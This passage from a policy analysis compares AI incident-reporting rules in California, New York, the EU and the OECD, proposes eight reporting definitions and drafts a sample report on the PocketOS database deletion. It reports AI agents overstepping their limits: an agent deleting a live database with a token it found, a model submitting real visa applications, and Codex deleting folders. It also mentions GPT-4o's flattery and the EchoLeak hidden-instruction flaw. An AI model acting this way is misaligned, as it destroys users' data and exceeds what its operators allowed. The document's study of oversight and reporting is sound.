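SB 53 covers some deliberate misuse, including stolen weights and help with weapons. But harm from dangerous information that a model provides does not count as a catastrophic risk if the information is available elsewhere in a substantially similar form.

A more surprising gap concerns cyberattacks. These qualify only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack that causes $1 billion in damage, the developer may not have to report it, because a human was supervising. (It would still have to report an attack that fell under another part of the definition.)

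This could also affect accidents and attacks involving ordinary customers. A developer might argue that a user who had to approve each command was supervising the agent, much as Tesla says its drivers supervise their cars. The word "meaningful" should limit that argument, because someone who clicks "approve" on hundreds of technical commands without understanding them provides little real oversight.

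The EU's definition has no equivalent exception. Misuse may help a provider show that its system did not cause the harm, but that is harder because the definition also covers harm caused indirectly. If a business puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use, the reporting duty passes to that business.

### A 13-hour outage and a user's death

Suppose an AI agent deletes the environment that one cloud service runs on, and the service is down for 13 hours. Suppose also that a user dies by suicide after long conversations in which a chatbot gave harmful replies. Both systems run on models large enough for all three laws to apply, and both events happen after every duty in those laws has taken effect.

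The table also includes the definition of an AI incident published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, although this definition doesn't require anyone to file a report.

| Definition | The outage | The death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California and New York | Drops out at the harm: nobody is hurt, and the damage is far below $1 billion | Probably drops out at "loss of control" |
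| EU, high-risk systems | Drops out at the first step: a general coding agent is not high-risk | Drops out at the first step: a general chatbot is not high-risk |
| EU, most capable models | Passes the first step, then drops out at the harm | Included if the replies may have contributed to the death |
| OECD (voluntary) | Depends on whether it harmed property or disrupted critical infrastructure | Included if the replies contributed, even indirectly |

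Amazon's description of its outage as "user error, not AI error" would not change any of these results. The laws don't cover the outage because it caused too little harm or involved the wrong type of system, so no one has to decide who was at fault.

The type of service might matter more in the EU. Cloud computing can be critical infrastructure under EU law, so an agent used as a safety component in running it could be a high-risk system. But the disruption would still have to be "serious and irreversible", and an outage that ends after 13 hours is hard to call irreversible. A provider could avoid reporting even a much more damaging outage if it eventually restored the service and the outage caused none of the other listed harms.

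The death is harder to classify in California and New York. One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, and the provision on deception covers deceiving the developer, not misleading a user. The remaining category is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", which neither state defines further. The California committee's analysis uses the phrase for models that behave harmfully while no human is directly controlling them. Taken literally, that could include a chatbot, since nobody at the company reviews each reply before the user sees it.

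A developer would argue that it could have changed or shut down the chatbot at any time. Most of the committee's examples also involve models that evade oversight or pursue a goal in unintended ways, so the developer probably has the better argument. New York's lower standard of proof would not change this, because a company can be certain that its chatbot contributed to a death and still conclude that the law does not cover that kind of event.

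In the EU, the developer of a sufficiently capable model would have to consider the same death under the separate duty for general-purpose models. The user's own decision would not automatically break an indirect link. The company would need to examine the conversations and report if they made a causal connection reasonably likely. (Whether it owed the family compensation would be a separate matter.)

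The OECD's definition covers the development, use or malfunction of any AI system and has no high-risk category. As quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, it includes any disruption of critical infrastructure, whether or not it is serious or irreversible, and harm of any size to "property, communities or the environment". It would cover PocketOS's lost data, at least if data count as property. But this breadth is of limited use without a legal duty to report, because the people who know what happened can stay silent, and reports then depend on journalists and volunteers. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that two leading voluntary databases offered no incentive to report and had only six data fields in common.

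### Why lawmakers chose narrow triggers

California's legislators wanted to address dangers that earlier technology did not pose. The committee's analysis follows advice from an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom had appointed after vetoing a stricter bill. The group recommended focusing on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from tools such as search engines. An untrained person could not previously get expert help with a biological weapon from a computer, whereas a script could already delete a database. The law's findings also mention the need to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

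When Governor Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Business groups in California argued that even 15 days to report an incident might be too short to establish all the facts. That objection is fairly weak, because developers can amend their reports later.

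A better argument for narrow triggers is that a duty to report every allegation could overwhelm a small state office and make dangerous incidents harder to notice. Hundreds of millions of people use the largest chatbots, and some of them will die by suicide or lose important files whatever the software does. The duty could also require companies to send the government many private conversations.

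Critics object that SB 53 leaves out much of the harm AI does, including disinformation, discrimination and governments' use of AI to deny people services (CalMatters, 2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This reliance is a serious weakness when the developer decides for itself whether an event qualifies.

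A threshold of 50 casualties also limits what a regulator can learn in time to prevent a disaster. The FDA found faults in infusion pumps by comparing many separate reports, and NHTSA uses individual crashes to look for defects in driver assistance. Reports in California's fourth category, deception of the developer, could provide some early warning but would not reveal a pattern of agents deleting customers' data. To limit the burden on companies, legislators could require short reports on deaths and major data losses only when a company's own records suggest that its model contributed.

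Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU's AI Act demands too much from high-risk systems and that the postponement bought time without fixing this. Her criticism applies mainly to requirements other than incident reporting. Reporting a death costs much less than redesigning and reassessing a product, so a legislature could reduce those other requirements and still keep the duty to report.

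New York can add to its rules without passing another law, because the new office may consider further reporting requirements, including for information gathered after a critical safety incident. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Those recommendations could change which companies have to report, but the department is not required to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

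## Reporting definitions tested on the cases

The new AI laws would have required companies to report few of the events in the earlier cases to a regulator. California officials judged that even the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the breach was reportable in Europe but that future breaches may not be. Companies still largely decide how, when and what to report, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*.

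In most of the cases, a company said something accurate about one component or one person, and many people took it as an explanation of the whole event. An Amazon engineer had too much access, CrowdStrike had not changed its version-numbered software on the morning of the outage, and Tesla tells drivers to watch the road. A rule against false statements would therefore have changed little. Deciding in advance which events a company must report and what it must record about them would help more.

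The cases differ in how many parties contributed to the harm, how easy the harm was to see, and when the company made the decision at issue. xAI and Amazon controlled almost everything that failed, while PocketOS depended on three suppliers. A crash leaves a wrecked car, but nobody can list the people whom GPT-4o's flattery affected in April 2025. Amazon blamed its engineer after the outage, whereas Tesla had chosen Level 2, and OpenAI had decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, before anyone reported harm. Reporting rules can address decisions made that early only if they specify which systems they cover.

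### Eight definitions

The following definitions combine and reword ideas that come mostly from the rules for cars and medical devices and from three proposals about AI. No law or standard contains the full set. Ezell and colleagues list what reports about agents should contain, and Sidhu and colleagues have drafted a reporting form. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out the contents of a mandatory scheme. "Company" here means any organisation that develops or deploys a system.

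1. *Trigger.* A company must report an event if serious harm occurred or nearly occurred and its system was or may have been involved, whatever the company thinks the cause was.
2. *Involvement.* A driving system was involved in a crash if it was on, or the driver tried to switch it on, in the 30 seconds before impact. Any other system was involved if its log contains an action or output that forms part of the events leading to the harm, and a company with no log must assume that it was.
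3. *Function.* A system's intended function, as its design documents, advertising and ordinary use reveal it, decides which reporting rules apply. Its name, release label and disclaimers do not.
4. *Configuration.* The company records exactly what was running: the model, scaffold, system prompt, content files, settings, tools and permissions, with the date on which each last changed.
5. *User conduct.* The company lists what users did as a contributing factor and may argue that it was the main one, but may never leave out an event on that ground.
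6. *Shared duty.* The model's developer, the product's maker and the deployer each have a duty to report. They can meet it with one linked report in which each completes and signs the part it controls.
7. *Former names.* The record keeps every name, codename and release label that the product or feature has had, so that a search for any of them finds it.
8. *Public versions.* Whenever a company changes part of a released configuration, it publishes a new version identifier and the date. Public incident records include that identifier.

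### Which events to report

The trigger combines the FDA's "may have been a factor" test with NHTSA's practice of collecting crash reports regardless of fault. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also defines incidents by their effects, but offers its wording as a working definition that may not be ready for practical use. Dixon and Frase want companies to report near misses too, because these differ from incidents only in outcome and can reveal what prevented the harm. Their example is a self-driving car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other car is at the junction.

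*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a near miss of this kind, in which an Anthropic model was tested on filling in a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. None went any further, and the department said its systems were never compromised, but the same behaviour with a bank's payment form could have cost somebody money. Anthropic reported the incident to the government. The White House then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, although the practices federal agencies published later that month are voluntary.

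A duty this broad could overwhelm a regulator with minor reports. Dixon and Frase leave general risks and unsafe conditions out of mandatory reporting partly for this reason. One workable rule would require companies to report individually, within five days, any death, injury needing hospital treatment, intrusion into another organisation's systems, or loss of a live service or someone's data for more than eight hours. Companies would report everything else, including near misses, in a quarterly count sorted by version and type of harm. The eight-hour limit is arbitrary, but fixing it stops each company from choosing its own.

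With this threshold, a single serious wrong can go unnoticed in a total. The woman whom Detroit police falsely accused after a faulty face match would be one entry in a table, unless legislators added breaches of fundamental rights to the list, as the EU has. Harm spread thinly over many people is even easier to miss. Companies could also file a short individual report whenever they withdraw an update because of how it behaved, as OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update, though some might then hesitate to withdraw one.

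In the definition of involvement, the 30-second window comes from NHTSA and the log comes from Ezell and colleagues, who want companies to record everything an agent receives and produces. A time limit would not suit software in general, because a fault can stay harmless for much longer. CrowdStrike's mismatched template did no harm for nearly five months, until a new rule used the missing field. The presumption about missing logs is necessary because a company could otherwise report less by recording less, as a carmaker can under NHTSA's definition of notice. The presumption will produce some reports about systems that had nothing to do with the harm, and companies should be able to withdraw those reports once they have evidence.

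Automated monitoring will not find every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Regulators should therefore also accept reports from the public, as Dixon and Frase proposed in an earlier paper for CSET.

### What to record

Intended function is probably the weakest of the eight definitions, because a company can describe modest intentions on paper. The proposed wording draws on NHTSA's rule on prototypes and the FDA's use of advertising as evidence. It would have let California's DMV weigh Tesla's product names and Elon Musk's predictions against the letters from Tesla's lawyer. The drawback is that a company might not know which rules apply until a regulator has decided.

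Ezell and colleagues separate the configuration information a company would report from what it would keep for investigators. The report would include the exact version, a link to any published system card, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. For each tool, it would give the version, what the tool let the agent do, and whether using it required a password or key. The company would keep the full logs, the change history, and details of how the agent got its access.

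Reporters using Sidhu and colleagues' form describe what the system did before explaining why, and are instructed to avoid causal explanations in that description. On this form, xAI would have had to describe Grok's posts before calling the update independent of the model. Reporters also mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, so a missing fact doesn't justify delaying the first report.

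The form requires each model's name and version, but has no separate field for the product's name, the system prompt or permissions. Someone reporting the PocketOS deletion could complete every required field about the system without mentioning Cursor or the token the agent found.

A reporter can tick user behaviour on the form as a contributing factor, alongside problems with the model, the system or the organisation. Dixon and Frase also list user misuse as a contributing factor, and would record it separately from technical causes. A tick alone would help a designer as little as the pump reports that said only "use error", so the company should also describe what the user did and what the system displayed or allowed at the time.

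Full logs can contain passwords, medical questions and months of private conversation. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacting the logs in the report and keeping complete copies for a limited period, which the company would extend if an investigation began. When they wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. Removing names protects people only partly because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, attackers can sometimes work out sensitive details from what is left.

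A reasonable rule would require companies to keep logs for at least 30 days, preserve the relevant ones as soon as anyone alleges harm, and let investigators read sensitive passages without copying them. For customers with no-storage agreements, the company could keep only a list of times, versions and actions. Investigators would sometimes lose useful evidence under these limits. Thirty days of logs would cover only a small part of conversations like Adam Raine's, which lasted months, and a list of actions cannot show what the user asked for.

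### Names, versions and trade secrets

Keeping a product's former names on a record takes little work, and NHTSA has already asked Tesla for data on Full Self-Driving under every earlier trade name. Requiring former names would also connect "Tesla Assisted Driving" to Full Self-Driving, and GPT-4.1 to the codename under which people first used it. Public databases have not always made such links easy. Agarwal and Nene found six data fields that two leading databases shared, and none of them was for the product's name or version.

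Public version identifiers go further than NHTSA's order, which lets companies keep theirs confidential. An identifier does not have to reveal system prompts or training changes, which companies will say are trade secrets, in some cases correctly. A company could publish a fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. It would give the file only to the regulator, which could use the fingerprint to check that it had received the right file.

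Outsiders could then see whether two incidents involved the same configuration. They still would not know what had changed between versions, and competitors would learn how often a company changes its product. Users would also need an easy way to find the identifier. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI already lets people attach a conversation ID to a complaint so that it can find the logs. OpenAI could display the version in the same place, which would help someone who does not know which of the two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol deleted a folder.

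### Who files the report

Dixon and Frase propose recording a system's provider, operator and deployer. Sidhu and colleagues' form repeats its questions for each system that may have contributed, and the authority gives the first report a number that later reports cite. Under the shared duty, which combines these ideas, whichever company learned of an event first would file a report and tell the others, and each would then add its own part. A small deployer might have little to add beyond what it asked the system to do and what it lost.

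Without a shared number, people can easily count one event twice. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* records the PocketOS deletion under 24 April 2026, while the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists the same event under 27 April. A linked report counts as one event but keeps each company's account separate. NHTSA allows a single report on behalf of several companies, which would lose those separate accounts. The main danger of a linked report is that the companies will agree on a story before filing, so each should be able to sign its part without the others' approval.

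Repeated failures need a similar compromise. When later events share the causes, harms and system of an earlier one, the AI Incident Database groups them under it as "variants". This keeps the list readable, but the record should also count how often the failure has happened, so that a fault that deletes a hundred people's files does not look like a single deletion.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually cannot see how people deploy them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed that such models could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from device to device, and let it adapt its strategy as it spreads. A model's developer should not have to report events it cannot know about. Its duty to report should begin when someone brings it an allegation, and should cover only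 the model. The deployer should describe the rest of the configuration.

Under this limit, some of the worst incidents may go unreported, because a criminal who deploys a model will not file a report. Technical tracing could help a little. Nvidia has described watermarks that identify output from its models, but of the eleven developers whose published safety frameworks Sidhu and colleagues surveyed, only Nvidia and Microsoft clearly mentioned any such downstream attribution. Matias and Zhang argue that open models and agents urgently need independent incident reporting, which would not depend on the developer or the deployer coming forward.

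Companies also fear that courts and the press will treat a report as an admission of fault. When Railway explained how the agent had got past its delayed deletion, Tom's Hardware wrote that the company appeared to "admit some culpability". Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about liability can discourage full reporting. The law could provide that filing is not an admission, as the FDA's rule does, and also bar claimants from using a prompt and truthful report to prove fault. Claimants could still demand the logs and other evidence behind the report. But a family suing over a death could be unable to use the company's most candid account of it to prove their case.

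An independent investigator would partly make up for that loss by publishing its own findings. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation. Dixon and Frase propose an agency similar to the National Transportation Safety Board. It would need money and specialists, and Ezell and colleagues doubt that regulators have enough specialists.

### The definitions applied to each incident

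The table omits the releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex because the complaints about them concerned documents and safeguards, not a harmful event. Of the eight definitions, only public versions would have applied to them.

| Incident | Move made | Definition that answers it | What remains unanswered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's Tay, 2016 | Microsoft presented a massive audience as the logical next step | Function | Whether a smaller test would have revealed the problem |
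| EchoLeak flaw in Copilot | Public notices left out the logs and defences | Configuration | Whether the model recognised the hidden instructions |
| Sepsis prediction errors | The developer said customers could tailor the model | Configuration | Why the advertised accuracy was wrong |
| Sports Illustrated articles | The publisher pointed to a supplier's assurances | Shared duty | Whether AI wrote them |
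| Detroit false accusation | The police chief blamed poor investigative work | User conduct | What officers knew about the match's reliability |
| OpenClaw agent's attack | The operator stayed anonymous | Shared duty | Who ran the agent |
| Key Largo crash, 2019 | Tesla said its technology had nothing to do with it | Involvement, user conduct | How much the name "Autopilot" contributed |
| FSD Beta crash, California, 2021 | Tesla's Level 2 classification kept it outside state rules | Function | Whether Tesla was building a self-driving car |
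| FSD traffic violations | Tesla changed "Beta" to "Supervised" | Former names, public versions | Whether attentive drivers could have intervened |
| Crash into a Texas home | None: investigators found that the driver had floored the accelerator | User conduct | Little |
| Ford BlueCruise crashes | None: Ford learned of them late | Involvement | How Ford would hear of the next one |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | OpenAI changed the model but not its name | Public versions | Who suffered, and how badly |
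| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | California officials put it below the threshold | Trigger | Whether EU law covers unreleased models |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | CrowdStrike stressed that the update was not code | Configuration | How far Delta prolonged its own disruption |
| Grok's "white genocide" replies | xAI blamed an unauthorised change | Configuration | Who made it |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | xAI called its update independent of the model | Configuration | How another model would have responded |
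| Grok's sexualised images | X warned users of consequences | User conduct | Whether X took adequate precautions |
| Claude Code's decline, 2026 | Anthropic traced it to the product, not the model | Public versions | What the worse code cost customers |
| Anthropic's visa applications | None: Anthropic reported them | Trigger | How many similar near misses went unreported |
| Amazon's Kiro outage | "User error, not AI error" | User conduct | Whether Kiro asked before deleting |
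| PocketOS deletion | The customer and the host each stressed others' faults | Shared duty, configuration | Whether Cursor had to ask for approval |
| Home folders deleted by Codex | OpenAI called it "an honest mistake" | Configuration, user conduct | Whether the same fault explains every loss |
| Claude and the linked Windows folders | Reddit users blamed the developer's precautions | User conduct | Whether the developer's account is accurate |
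| William Baude's lecture notes | Claude's apology blamed "carelessness" | Configuration | Which model and program he used |
| Air Canada's fare advice | The airline denied liability for its chatbot | Shared duty | How many other customers got the same answer |
| Adam Raine's death | OpenAI cited misuse and its terms | Trigger, user conduct | Whether ChatGPT made a substantial difference |
| Sewell Setzer's death | Google said the app belonged to another company | Shared duty | How much the app owed to Google's technology |
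| Infusion pump deaths | Some manufacturers blamed nurses' typing | User conduct | What share of deaths design caused |

A company could answer many of the remaining questions from its own records. Amazon should know whether Kiro asked for approval, and xAI should know which employee changed the prompt. A court or an outside investigator has to answer others, such as what ChatGPT contributed to a suicide, and a report can only preserve the evidence they would need.

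Under the rule on user conduct, Tesla would have to report the Texas crash, but reporting it would not imply that Tesla was at fault. The record would still show that the driver caused it.

### A sample report on PocketOS

The sample below is a joint follow-up report as it might have looked about a week after the deletion. It draws mainly on Crane's and Railway's accounts and The Deep Dive's news story *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*. It uses Sidhu and colleagues' terms "known", "estimated" and "unknown", and adds "disputed" because several companies would be filing together.

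| Field | Entry | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | An AI coding agent deleted the storage volume that held PocketOS's live database | Known |
| Start | Afternoon of 24 April 2026; the deletion took nine seconds | Known |
| Detection | Within ten minutes, when Crane alerted Railway | Estimated |
| End | Evening of 26 April, when Railway restored the data | Estimated |
| Trigger | Loss of live data for more than eight hours | Known |
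| Involvement | The agent sent Railway the deletion command | Known |
| Function | Coding agent that can run commands, on a routine task in staging | Known |
| Product | Cursor, made by Anysphere; version not published | Version unknown |
| Former names | None supplied | Unknown |
| Model | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | Known |
| System prompt and project rules | Included a ban on destructive git commands unless the user asked for them; full text not published | Partly known |
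| Content files | An unrelated file contained the token | Known |
| Tools | A command-line request to an older part of Railway's programming interface | Known |
| Permissions | Token with access to everything in the Railway account, which Crane had created to manage web domains | Known |
| Narrower tokens | Railway says they existed; Crane says every token had full power | Disputed |
| Approval setting | Whether Cursor had to ask before running the command | Unknown |
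| Safeguards at the host | 48 hours to undo a deletion in the dashboard, none for this command | Known |
| People affected | PocketOS, car-rental businesses and their customers; number not published | Number unknown |
| Harm | Missing bookings and customer records, and a weekend of manual work; some new customers vanished from the restored database while billing continued | Known; cost unknown |
| Data still missing | None, according to Railway; three months' worth, according to The Deep Dive | Disputed |
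| Model as a factor | Claude chose to delete a volume without a request to do so | Known |
| Product as a factor | Cursor let the command run | Known |
| User conduct | PocketOS stored a powerful token where the agent could find it and had no recent copy elsewhere | Known |
| Host as a factor | Railway offered no undo for this command and did not make the choice of token clear | Known |
| Changes since | Railway added the 48-hour delay and now also delays the deletion of backups; nothing published by Cursor or Anthropic | Partly known |
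| Linked records | AI Incident Database 1469; OECD entry of 27 April | Known |

PocketOS or Anysphere could probably say whether approval was on, which is the most important missing fact. If it was, other Cursor customers would need an urgent warning.

The disagreement about missing data should also be easy to resolve, because PocketOS can count its bookings. The Deep Dive may have confused Crane's first restoration, from an old backup, with Railway's later recovery of the database. The OECD entry mentions a 30-hour outage, but Crane wrote that he had waited 30 hours for an answer about recovery. With a dated follow-up from each company, an incident database would not have to rely on early news stories for such details.

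The AI Incident Database's automatic classification lists "AI" as the main cause, which is defensible because the agent chose to delete the volume. But a researcher who sorted incidents by that label would not see the token or the lack of an undo. The sample also leaves the agent's so-called confession out of the contributing factors, because an explanation generated afterwards is only supporting evidence.

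Filling in the form also exposes a gap in the shared duty. Railway did not develop the model, make the coding agent or deploy it, so the draft definition would not require it to report anything. But Railway carried out the deletion and made the change most likely to prevent another. Abdelwahab voluntarily supplied much of Railway's account. The definition should also require any supplier whose system carried out the harmful action to complete its part of the form when another party files. This would burden hosting companies that had only obeyed a valid command, so they should have to complete their part only for individual reports above the threshold.
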